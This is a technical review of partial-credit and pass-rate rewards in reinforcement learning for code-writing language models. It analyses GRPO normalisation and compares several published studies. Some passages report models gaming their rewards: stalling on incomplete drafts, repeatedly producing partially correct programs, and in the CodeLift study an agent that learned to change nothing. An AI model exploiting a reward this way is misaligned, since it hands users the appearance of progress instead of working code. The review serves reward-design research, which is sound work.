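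The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The final potential depends on the agent's actions, so it must be zero. Grześ gives an example of a task with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent earns 1000 for the worthless ending and 110 for the good one. The final potential must also be zero when an episode runs out of time, because the state in which it stops is then the final one.

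Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the task, any added reward other than potential-based shaping may make a suboptimal policy look best. Other rewards may still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

### A single program

When a model submits one program and stops, the starting state is the problem statement and the final state is the finished program, whose potential must be zero. The extra reward totals −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every program written for that problem. Any partial credit that differs between programs A and D is therefore not potential-based.

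Assigning potentials to unfinished text does not help, because the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are summed. This holds even if a designer gives a higher potential to a half-written program that has no syntax errors so far. GRPO and RLOO normally use only the total reward of each program, so a group in which every program fails stays uninformative. The theorem guarantees safety in this setting by removing exactly the reward differences that partial credit is meant to supply.

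Ordinary partial credit amounts to leaving the final potential in the reward. If Φ is the pass rate and the designer doesn't set it to zero at the end, a program earns its all-or-nothing reward plus its pass rate. This is the general sum with w_p = 1 and B = 1, and its break-even rate for program D is 0.4.

Extra credit can change which policy is best, because a real model chooses between approaches with uncertain results. In the previous section's group of 16, the pass rate favoured reliable brute force over an efficient algorithm that worked a quarter of the time, while the all-or-nothing reward favoured the algorithm. A model that could write any program at will should still write a correct one, since a correct program scores highest as long as no auxiliary term interferes.

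### Several drafts

Potential-based shaping is more useful when the model can revise its work. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), the model writes a complete program at each turn and sees its results on a set of public tests. The episode ends when a program passes all of them or the turns run out. A program that passes the public tests counts as correct only if it also passes a set of private tests. For simplicity, the example below uses a single set of tests, no discounting and a limit of five turns.

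One run produces three drafts with pass rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Another resubmits its third draft until the turns run out, with pass rates of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Both reward schemes give 1 for a correct final program, and the rows differ only in what the designer adds.

| Added reward | Run that solves the problem | Run that stalls at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pass rate at every turn | 2.8 | 3.5 |
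| Change in pass rate | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Change in pass rate, last potential taken back | 1.0 | 0 |

Rewarding the pass rate at every turn can make stalling worth more than solving the problem, because success ends the rewards. With n turns left, repeating a draft with pass rate p receives n·p, while finishing at once receives 1 plus the completion bonus. Without a bonus, stalling with two turns left receives more than finishing if the pass rate is above 0.5. A later section describes a code-repair agent that had no reason to finish and stopped ending its episodes.

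Rewarding the change in pass rate removes this incentive. The successful run earns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for its three drafts, and the stalled run earns nothing for its repeats. But the rewards still add up to the pass rate of the last draft, so the break-even problem remains. To remove that too, the designer must set the potential to zero when the episode ends. The successful run then earns 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, which add up to zero, and the stalled run loses its 0.9 at the end. Omitting the shaping reward on the last turn would not be enough. Grześ points out that the potential of the state before the end would remain in the total, so the successful run would keep 0.6.

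Subtracting the potential again gives each episode the same total as the all-or-nothing reward, so shaping doesn't help an optimiser that compares only whole episodes. It helps methods that estimate the value of each turn separately, such as those with a critic, because some of the reward arrives earlier. These methods receive a reward of 0.4 as soon as the second draft improves on the first.

How much this helps depends on the potential. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if Φ equals the best return obtainable from each state. For a draft, that return is the chance of eventually reaching a correct program, and the pass rate may be a poor estimate of it. Program D passes 80% of its tests but may need a complete rewrite, while an efficient program with one wrong index may pass none and need a single edit. If the final potential is set to zero, these estimation errors slow learning but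 don't change the best policy.

Most published multi-turn rewards still give some credit for partially correct programs at the end. *ReVeal* (2025), which trains a model to alternate between writing code and writing tests for it, includes the final program's pass rate in its outcome reward and bases further rewards on each draft's pass rate. *COBALT* (2026) uses a staged reward for correctness because models trained on the continuous pass rate in preliminary experiments learned to keep producing partially correct programs. It adds 0.1 times the difference between the new draft's pass rate and the best earlier pass rate.

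This improvement term resembles a change in potential, but it acts as ordinary partial credit with a small weight. COBALT trains on one new draft at a time, with the earlier drafts already in the prompt. Every program sampled from that prompt is therefore compared with the same best earlier pass rate, and subtracting a group mean removes that shared value, leaving 0.1 times the new program's pass rate.

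*Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results and faster, steadier learning when the pass rate is rewarded at every step, with extra penalties for execution failures, than with an all-or-nothing reward. Its agent rewrites the prompt for a code model rather than the code itself. The result is compatible with the warning about stalling, because under the theorem such rewards can change the best policy but need not do so in every task. An agent also has to discover the higher-reward behaviour before it can learn it.

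### Why smaller partial credit may not have a weaker effect

For single programs, safety therefore depends on keeping partial credit small, as recommended in the previous section. This works only if a smaller reward leads to a smaller update, which is often not the case with GRPO.

Take a group of four programs with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.043, so GRPO gives the last program an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. With rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, both the mean and the standard deviation are ten times as large and the advantages are the same. A program that merely compiles gets the same push as a correct one would have received. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only if the credit is about as tiny.)

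| Rewards in the group | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.025, −0.025, −0.025, +0.075 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | +0.74, +0.49, +0.49, −1.72 | +0.30, +0.20, +0.20, −0.70 |
| 1, 0.45, 0.45, 0 | +1.48, −0.07, −0.07, −1.34 | +0.525, −0.025, −0.025, −0.475 |

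*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two programs, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

This undermines the rule that total partial credit should not exceed the success rate q. Suppose that each group of 16 contains eight brute-force programs that earn 0.01 and eight attempts at a full solution that earn 1 if they work and 0 if they fail. The attempts earn a higher average reward than the brute-force programs once they succeed more than 1% of the time. But whenever all eight attempts fail, GRPO gives each brute-force program an advantage of +1 and each attempt an advantage of −1. At a success rate of 10%, this happens in 43% of groups. Averaged over all groups, the attempts have a negative total advantage until their success rate reaches about 16%. Reducing the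 credit from 0.01 to 0.001 would barely change this threshold. Larger groups would lower it, because more of them would contain at least one success.

Without division by the standard deviation, the threshold is 1%, as expected from the average rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the division for a different reason, the extra weight it gives to very easy and very hard questions. For all-or-nothing rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. The effect is more extreme for partial credit. When no program passes, the standard deviation is proportional to the credit, so dividing by it cancels the weight the designer gave to partial credit.

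Dr. GRPO computes the advantage as just the reward minus the group mean. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that this equals RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor, so small credit has a small effect under both. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length. That division gives short responses with a positive advantage a larger update per token, so it would favor a short stub that earns some credit over a long program with the same advantage.

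The experimental evidence on the division is weaker than the algebraic argument. Li and colleagues saw pass-rate rewards speed up early training under GRPO but much less under RLOO, and they suggest this amplification as a plausible cause. Removing the division can also cause problems. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GRPO without the division matched the correctness gains of GDPO, their own method (explained below), but did not converge on the format reward. Without rescaling, a reward with a small range can easily have little effect on training. That is usually what the designer wants for partial credit, but it is a problem for a format that the rest of the system relies on.

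### When an incomplete program has a positive advantage

The optimiser may reinforce incomplete programs even when the group contains a correct one. Suppose a correct program earns 1, two incomplete programs earn 0.9 each, and a fourth program earns 0. The mean is 0.7, so before any division by the standard deviation, the correct program has an advantage of +0.3 and each incomplete program has +0.2. The incomplete programs' combined advantage of +0.4 is larger than the correct program's. Multiplying the partial credit by 0.5 lowers the mean to 0.475 and each incomplete program's advantage to −0.025.

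The general condition follows from the definition of the mean. Let a share c of the group be correct, with reward R_full, and let the incomplete programs earn m on average. The group mean is c·R_full + (1 − c)·m. An incomplete program with reward r lies above it exactly when

(r − m) / (R_full − m) > c

The left side is the break-even formula from the previous section, with the average incomplete program in place of the failed attempt. An incomplete program becomes more likely whenever the group's success rate is below that break-even rate. In the example, m is 0.6 and the left side is 0.75, far above the success rate of 0.25. After halving, the left side is 0.21, which is below the success rate. The condition is the same for GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO because their advantages always have the same sign.

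If λ multiplies all partial credit, with R_full fixed at 1 and r and m as the values before scaling, the incomplete program has a positive advantage when

λ > c / (r − (1 − c)·m)

provided that the denominator is positive. (If it is not, no λ up to 1 lifts the program above the mean.) For the group above, the limit is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. If no program is correct, c is zero, and any positive λ reinforces the incomplete programs that score above average. Scaling cannot change this. It can only make the update smaller, and only without the division by the standard deviation.

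A designer usually cannot know m in advance, but a worst-case limit needs only the group size. The mean is lowest when the group has one correct program, one incomplete program with reward r and G − 2 programs that earn nothing. It is then (R_full + r)/G, which is at least r if

r ≤ R_full / (G − 1)

If no reward is negative, partial credit below this limit never gives an incomplete program a positive advantage in a group that contains a correct one. The limit is a third of the full reward for groups of four and about 0.067 for groups of 16. For the group of programs A to E, it is 0.25, so D's pass rate of 0.8 is more than three times the limit. Having many easy tests makes it harder to stay below the limit, since they raise the pass rates of programs that solve little of the problem.

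This limit protects against reinforcing incomplete programs, but training may still discourage correct ones. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct output can have a negative advantage when the reward includes auxiliary terms. Under SecureCodeRL's combined reward, for example, a correct program with a security score of 0.2 earns 0.68. If the rest of its group is two clean programs that pass 80% of the tests (0.95 each) and one that prints 0 (0.76), the mean reward is 0.835. The correct program then has an advantage of −0.155 and the one that prints 0 has −0.075, so training discourages the correct program more.

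Without auxiliary terms this cannot happen, since every correct program has the highest reward in its group. Restricting an auxiliary term to correct programs keeps them ranked above incorrect ones, but a correct program can still have a negative advantage. Under RLPF's scores, a group might consist of a correct program as fast as the expert's (1.26), a correct but slow one (0.15), one with wrong output (0.10) and one that crashes (0.05). The mean is 0.39, so a group-mean baseline would make the slow program less likely even though it is correct, which may be acceptable while fast programs are common.

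### Raising the baseline

A designer can change the baseline that the optimiser subtracts from each reward instead of reducing partial credit. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the group mean with the larger of the mean and a fixed threshold that separates acceptable rewards from failures, so no failure can have a positive advantage. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge which of two answers was correct, with rewards of −2, −1, 0.5 and 1 and a threshold of 0. In a representative batch from early GRPO training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage. In one case, a wrong judgement earned −1 in a group that averaged −1.125, so GRPO reinforced it.

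After training on judgements of code, the model using the new baseline averaged 65.5% on code, compared with 67.1% for GRPO. On mathematics, which it had not been trained on, it scored 61.7%, compared with 60.2% for GRPO. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence of better generalisation, but the differences are small and the task is judging programs rather than writing them.

For program writing, the threshold has to lie between the rewards of the best incomplete program and a correct one. Subtracting a threshold of 0.95 from rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gives advantages of +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.95. The incomplete programs no longer gain, but the correct one gains only slightly. A completion bonus widens the gap between their rewards and allows a stronger positive signal. When every program fails, their probabilities all fall, but least for those that pass the most tests. This keeps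 some of the information in partial credit. The fixed baseline of Nie and colleagues discards that information because it is used with an all-or-nothing reward.

Lowering λ or raising the baseline does not fix the order in which partial credit ranks failed programs. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which an early training group contained no correct program, and had another model compare each failed program with a correct solution. In 225 of the groups, at least one program with a fundamentally unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while one that needed only small repairs had a negative advantage.

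### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds all reward components together before it compares programs, which can hide what earned the reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with two programs and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one program earns nothing, the other has the same advantage, 0.71, whether it earns one reward or both. Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each component separately within the group and then adds up the results:

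A = w₁·(r₁ − mean₁)/std₁ + w₂·(r₂ − mean₂)/std₂ + …

A program that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41, compared with 0.71 for a program that earns only one. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which preserves their relative sizes across groups.

For partial credit, the important change is that the weights come after the normalisation. Suppose the all-or-nothing reward has a weight of 1 and the pass rate has a weight of 0.1. If no program in a group of four passes every test and only one passes any, the all-or-nothing reward contributes nothing and the pass rate gives that program +0.17, compared with +1.73 under GRPO. The weight therefore works again, even with division by the standard deviation. It must be applied to the normalised component, because normalisation would cancel a factor of 0.1 applied to the pass rate itself. For the same reason, passing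 one test out of 100 would count as much as passing 99 if the other three programs passed none.

Adjusting the weights may still not be enough when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that models often concentrated on the easier reward regardless of its weight, and that giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better. This rule can be applied to rewards for style or speed, but it doesn't work for compilation credit if the harder reward is for passing every test, because only correct programs would then receive what was meant to be partial credit.

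A refinement reduces the weight of a reward as the model masters it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by (1 − s)^k, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its range and k sets the strength of the effect. This can turn a positive total advantage negative. Suppose a program runs but gives wrong output, with normalised advantages of +0.6 for running and −0.4 for its pass rate. With equal weights, its total advantage is +0.2, so training reinforces it. If programs on average earn 90% of the running reward and 35% of the test reward, the total becomes negative once k exceeds ln(0.6/0.4)/ln(0.65/0.10), or about 0.22.

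They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model with one reward for the pass rate and another for running without errors. The average pass rate was higher than with GDPO on APPS (53.8% vs. 53.2%), CodeContests (20.6% vs. 19.2%) and Codeforces (12.9% vs. 10.6%), but lower on TACO. Programs with compilation or runtime errors were slightly more common on three of the four benchmarks. The results don't show whether more programs were correct, because the average pass rate also rises when incomplete programs pass a few more tests.

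## Experiments comparing all-or-nothing rewards with the fraction of tests passed

The average fraction of tests passed can rise while the number of correct programs stays flat, so a fair comparison of the two rewards counts only the programs that pass every test. It also trains the same model once with each reward and keeps everything else fixed. Li and colleagues ran four such pairs. With one attempt per problem, the two rewards tied in three pairs and the all-or-nothing reward did better in the fourth. With 16 attempts, the models trained with the all-or-nothing reward solved more problems in all four pairs. Single-attempt results from other comparisons in 2025 and 2026 are mixed, with gaps of about two points in either direction.

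### Four pairs of training runs

The training set had 2,641 problems from LeetCode, a site for interview practice, and 880 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated contest problems. The test set had newer problems from the same sources, 228 from LeetCode and 175 from LiveCodeBench. Li and colleagues trained two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one that does not, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained all three with GRPO and also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO.

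Each run made 768 updates with 16 programs per problem, or about 14 passes through the training problems. The learning rate was constant and there was no KL penalty. Each batch was used for only one update, so clipping never took effect, and GRPO and RLOO differed only in how they computed advantages. Li and colleagues did not tune these settings separately for each reward. This makes the comparison controlled, but leaves open whether the pass-rate reward would do better with settings tuned for it.

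The scores are percentages of the 403 test problems.

| Model and method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the DeepSeek model's GRPO runs, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead of the all-or-nothing reward early in training, but its lead shrank to 0.3 points by the end. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller.

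Li and colleagues conclude that the pass rate brings no reliable improvement, but their scores for several attempts favour the all-or-nothing reward more clearly than this suggests. Averaged over the four pairs, the pass rate is behind by 0.6 points at one attempt, 0.7 at four, 1.2 at eight and 1.9 at sixteen. When the results are split by benchmark, each reward wins four of the eight comparisons at pass@1, while the all-or-nothing reward wins seven and ties one at pass@16.

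They report no repeated seeds or error bars, so it is hard to say how much of this is noise. For the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, they list which test problems each version solved at least once in 16 attempts. Both versions solved 216 problems and neither solved 164. The all-or-nothing version alone solved 15, and the pass-rate version alone solved 8. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

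Scores also change when the programs are sampled again. According to the list, the all-or-nothing version solved 82 LiveCodeBench problems, but its pass@16 score implies 85, presumably because the two figures come from separate samples. That difference equals 1.7 points on LiveCodeBench. No single pair is therefore convincing evidence of a real loss at 16 attempts, and the case for one depends on the fact that all four pairs show a loss. The pairs are not fully independent, since they share their test problems and two of them share a base model.

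The pattern would fit the break-even analysis, because a pass-rate reward favours safe incomplete programs over risky attempts on problems that the policy rarely solves, and these are the problems that separate pass@16 from pass@1. Another explanation is that the pass rate produces updates from groups that are uninformative under the all-or-nothing reward, so the policy may change more in 768 steps and lose more of its variety. The published scores fit both explanations.

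Results on the training problems provide little evidence for the strongest argument for partial credit, that it should let a model learn to solve problems it otherwise could not. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the two versions agreed on 97% of the problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. Of the remaining 97, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45. Training on the pass rate therefore solved about 6% of the roughly 820 problems that all-or-nothing training left unsolved, but failed on about as many that all-or-nothing training solved.

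### How one update affects a known correct program

The pass rate did supply more signal. Among the informative groups in the DeepSeek model's pass-rate run, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the programs in them passed some tests but not all. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction in which the extra updates moved the model.

They took an early checkpoint from that run and picked out problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs was correct. These are the groups where the pass rate should help most. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions to the same problems, and they kept the 392 problems for which one of its solutions passed every test. For each problem they made one small GRPO update from the failed programs alone and measured the change in the log-probability of the known solution:

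Δ = log π_new(solution) − log π_old(solution)

If Δ is positive, the update has made the known solution more likely. Training itself never used these solutions.

A short expansion explains what Δ depends on. For a small step of size η,

Δ ≈ η·(A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A₁₆s₁₆)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of program i, and sᵢ, the inner product of the log-probability gradients of program i and the known solution, measures how much making program i more likely also raises the probability of the known solution. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so if every program had the same s, the sum would be zero whatever the rewards. Δ is positive only if programs with high pass rates also tend to have high s. Suppose two programs have an advantage of +1 and s values of 3 and 1, while two others have an advantage of −1 and s values of 2 each. The sum is 3 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 0, although each program alone would have changed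 the model.

The measured values of Δ clustered tightly around zero. For comparison, Li and colleagues rewrote each known solution without changing what it does, added the rewritten version to the group with a reward of 1, and repeated the update. Δ then shifted clearly upwards under both rewards.

The setup nearly guarantees that shift. A rewritten solution closely resembles the original, so its s should be large, and a single correct program among 17 has a GRPO advantage of 4.0 under the all-or-nothing reward. The more relevant comparison is with the all-or-nothing reward on the original groups, where every advantage is zero and Δ is exactly zero. The pass rate's average effect was about the same as no update at all, so the probe gives a reason why the pass rate did not help on these problems but no direct evidence that it did harm.

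The method has other limits. One update on one problem is weak evidence about hundreds of updates on thousands of problems, whose effects can accumulate and carry over between problems. The probe also tracks only one correct program per problem, the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Most problems have many correct solutions, and an update could raise their total probability without changing the probability of that program. The sample also leaves out problems that DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve, which may be the ones where the model most needs partial credit.

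### Promising and unpromising failures

To find out why the group effect is so small, Li and colleagues repeated the probe with one program at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some programs made the known solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects partly cancelled.

The grid problem illustrates the conflict. The brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program in its group had a logical error and passed fewer tests, but it was closer to the known solution and easier to repair. The pass-rate update therefore made the brute-force program more likely and the other program less likely.

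To estimate how common this is, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the known solution and name the cause of the failure. Programs close to the known solution that needed only a small patch counted as helpful. Programs with a different core algorithm, a heuristic fitted to the tests, or an approach that was too slow counted as harmful. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

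This makes the pass rate an unreliable but still somewhat useful guide. In the other 63.5% of mixed groups, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one. The comparison also depends on how many programs of each kind a group contains, because the best of ten programs will usually beat the best of two.

As reported in the previous section, the update reinforced at least one harmful program and discouraged at least one helpful one in 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%). Such conflicts arise easily in groups of 16 programs. If eight were helpful and eight harmful, and each had an even chance of scoring above the mean regardless of its kind, nearly every group would contain a conflict. Even a fairly informative reward would often produce conflicts, so although they are common, this figure doesn't measure how much they slow training.

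It also depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with other prompts and with a second model, GPT-5.4.

| Judge | Prompt | Best harmful program passes more tests (share of mixed groups) | Opposed advantages (share of all groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | original | 36.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | pass rate hidden | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | stricter definition of harmful | 32.2% | 21.7% |
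| DeepSeek-R1 | stricter definition of a near miss | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | original | 28.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | the three variants | 34.4% to 37.4% | 21.5% to 26.6% |

The 36.5% figure holds up well. The 57.4% figure is the highest of the eight results, and GPT-5.4 finds conflicts in fewer than half as many groups with the same prompt. The original prompt also told the judge each program's pass rate, and hiding the pass rates lowered DeepSeek-R1's figure by 15 points.

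Agreement between two judges would not show that programs labeled helpful do more to lead the model to correct ones. Both judges compare each program with one known solution, so they may label a program harmful when it uses a different but valid algorithm and has a single bug. The labels also describe how much editing a person would need to do, whereas the model learns by changing its probabilities over many problems. A direct test would reinforce only the programs with one label and count how many correct programs the model writes afterwards.

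### Two studies of the same model that disagree

Two other groups compared the rewards on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and got opposite results. Both used the comparison as a baseline for a new method. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) develops a reward schedule, and *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops VeRPO, which gives tests different weights.

Wang, Li and Cheng trained on KodCode, a synthetic collection of programming problems, and let the model submit one program per problem. They ran each experiment with three seeds. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 48.4% when rewarded for the fraction of tests passed and 47.9% with the all-or-nothing reward, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds. The fractional reward also led by 0.5 points with the four-billion-parameter version of the model and by 0.4 with the 14-billion-parameter version,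 and its mean score was higher in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The gaps in the averages are two to three times their standard errors, so the advantage is small but probably real under this protocol.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 7,436 contest problems from TACO, giving it up to four turns per problem, with test results after each. On problems from Codeforces, a contest site, the model scored 29.41% when trained with the fraction of tests passed as the reward and 31.61% when trained with the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers report no repeated runs.

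Both studies report scores for both rewards on the same five benchmarks. Two of these come from BigCodeBench, which tests whether a model can combine calls to many software libraries. The Codeforces problems come from the CodeElo benchmark.

| Benchmark | One turn, KodCode: all-or-nothing | One turn, KodCode: pass rate | Four turns, TACO: all-or-nothing | Four turns, TACO: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
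| HumanEval+ | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.23 | 91.69 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 36.4 | 37.0 | 60.91 | 59.45 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 16.5 | 16.9 | 43.32 | 43.49 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.8 | 28.6 | 30.50 | 29.64 |
| Codeforces | 26.6 | 27.0 | 31.61 | 29.41 |

In the four-turn study, rewarding the fraction of tests passed gave higher scores than the all-or-nothing reward on two benchmarks and lower scores on three, averaging 0.8 points lower. The Codeforces gap is the largest of the five, so quoting it alone overstates the difference between the two rewards.

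In the single-turn study, using the pass rate instead of the all-or-nothing reward reduced syntax errors, crashes and timeouts by a combined 1.4 percentage points. Wrong answers rose by 0.9 points and correct programs by 0.5. About a third of the reduction in failures therefore produced correct programs, and the rest replaced programs like A and B with programs like C and D. RLTF reports a similar change in its larger model.

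### What could explain the disagreement

Division by the standard deviation does not seem to explain why pass-rate rewards do worse in some experiments, even though it amplifies small partial credit when no program in a group is correct. Wang, Li and Cheng used GRPO with its usual normalisation and found a gain, while Wang, Liu and colleagues left out the division in their pass-rate run and found a loss. In the four-pair study, the DeepSeek model also finished with similar gaps under GRPO and RLOO (+0.3 and −0.2 respectively at pass@1, −2.0 and −1.7 at pass@16). The division seems to affect how fast the pass rate helps early in training more than it affects the final result.

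*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) tests a related reward under Dr. GRPO, which also does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The reward depends on the largest inputs a program can handle. A program earns 1/6 for passing every test with inputs up to length 100, 2/6 for inputs up to 1,000, and so on up to 1 for passing all tests. This is the same as averaging six all-or-nothing rewards with increasingly strict conditions. A brute-force program that handles inputs up to 10,000 earns half the full reward, so the break-even success rate for attempting a full solution is 0.5 if a failed attempt earns nothing. The reward signal was smoother than with a single all-or-nothing reward, but the final share of solved problems did not improve. A continuous version of the reward did slightly worse.

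The number of turns might matter more, although Wang, Liu and colleagues changed both the type of reward and whether it applied to the whole episode or to each draft. Their all-or-nothing reward applies to the whole episode, so a poor first draft gains credit if a later draft passes every test. Their pass-rate run scores each draft separately and compares it with the average draft in the group, so a first draft that passes few tests has a negative advantage even if it leads to a correct second one. This avoids the incentive to stall, because no draft collects the rewards of later ones, but it also removes credit for drafts that make later success possible. Part of the loss could therefore come from scoring drafts separately rather than from the pass rate itself.

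One result supporting this reading is that adding the all-or-nothing advantage for the whole episode to the pass-rate advantage for each draft raised the Codeforces score above 35%, higher than with either reward alone. However, single-turn results show that multiple turns can't be the whole explanation. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, compares the two rewards on contest problems with a 24-billion-parameter model. After 250 steps, the model trained on the pass rate scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. Its answers also grew in length more slowly, which may mean that it learned less extended reasoning.

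The training problems are a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated their effect. For 53% of the TACO problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed them. An incomplete program can easily have a pass rate above 0.9 on such a problem, and its break-even rate is then also above 0.9 if a failed attempt passes nothing. A test that every program in the group passes has no effect on the advantages, but it still makes the gap between an incomplete program and a correct one a smaller fraction of the full reward. The LeetCode problems in the four-pair study average about 100 tests each, close to the 104 in this TACO set.

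Training signal was similarly scarce in the two Qwen3-8B studies. Under the all-or-nothing reward, 66% of groups were uninformative in the single-turn study and typically 60% to 70% in the four-turn one. Testing the effect of the data would require training the same model on KodCode and on TACO, with both rewards and the same number of turns.

Random variation between runs could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the single-turn study, Codeforces scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.6 across seeds. If the four-turn runs varied by the same amount, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.8, and a gap of 2.2 would be unusual. But that gap is the largest of five, and scores may vary more when training runs over several turns.

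Before any training, Qwen3-8B scores 16.2% on Codeforces problems in one study and 20.77% in the other, for single attempts with the same sampling settings. This 4.6-point gap, due to differences in evaluation, is twice the gap between the scores the two rewards produce, so only differences within each study are very informative.

The stopping point also matters because runs rewarded by pass rate often improve faster at first. In the single-turn study, the pass-rate run reached the all-or-nothing run's final validation score in 79% of the iterations and 81% of the computing time. Wang, Li and Cheng also chose each run's checkpoint by its validation score, which protects an early lead from being lost later. This would favour the pass rate if its advantage fades with longer training, as it did for the DeepSeek model. *Magistral*'s result fits this pattern less well, since the pass-rate run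 was already behind after 250 steps, even though it trained faster and discarded a third as much data because of identical rewards.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports the clearest contrary result. The reasoning model it describes scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench when trained on the pass rate and 59.2 when trained on all-or-nothing rewards. The paper also cites the higher average reward during training as an advantage of the pass rate, but this doesn't show that the programs were better, since incomplete programs often receive more reward under the pass rate than under all-or-nothing rewards.

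Much of the disagreement disappears when pass@1 and pass@16 are considered separately. Both Qwen3-8B studies report only pass@1. Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model gained 0.3 points at pass@1, close to the 0.5 that Wang, Li and Cheng found, but lost 2.0 points at pass@16. Wang, Li and Cheng's models could have lost coverage of hard problems in the same way without it showing in the published scores. Their evaluation drew eight programs per problem, so the data for calculating pass@8 should already exist.

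In single-turn training on contest-style problems, models rewarded for the fraction of tests passed finish between about 2 points below and 1.8 points above models given all-or-nothing rewards on pass@1. The evidence that the fractional reward shortens training is stronger than the evidence that it lastingly improves correctness. A team that needs one good program from a fixed computing budget might reasonably use it, but a team that samples many programs and keeps any that work has more reason to avoid it.

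### Credit for programs that attempt nothing

In most of these comparisons, a program had to solve part of a problem to earn much credit. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed can work far worse when a program that does nothing already passes most of them.

When a model repairs an existing software project, some tests usually fail at the start and should pass after the repair, but most already pass and are there to catch new damage. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model as an agent that explores a project, edits its code and runs tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the all-or-nothing reward raised pass@1 from 26.0% to 34.6%. With the raw pass rate as the reward, performance collapsed early, and the last checkpoint they evaluated was at step 50.

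The break-even formula gives a likely reason. Suppose that 95 of 100 tests already pass. An agent that changes nothing earns 0.95, and a correct repair earns 1. If a failed repair makes 20 of the passing tests fail and fixes none of the others, it earns 0.75. Attempting a repair is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than (0.95 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 80% of the time. Under the all-or-nothing reward, changing nothing earns 0, so a repair is worth attempting if it has any chance of success.

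With the pass rate as the reward, the average penalty for breaking working tests was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned from this reward to avoid making changes. Their comparison used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot have caused the result. They trained each method with only one seed, but a collapse is less likely to be due to chance than a gap of half a point.

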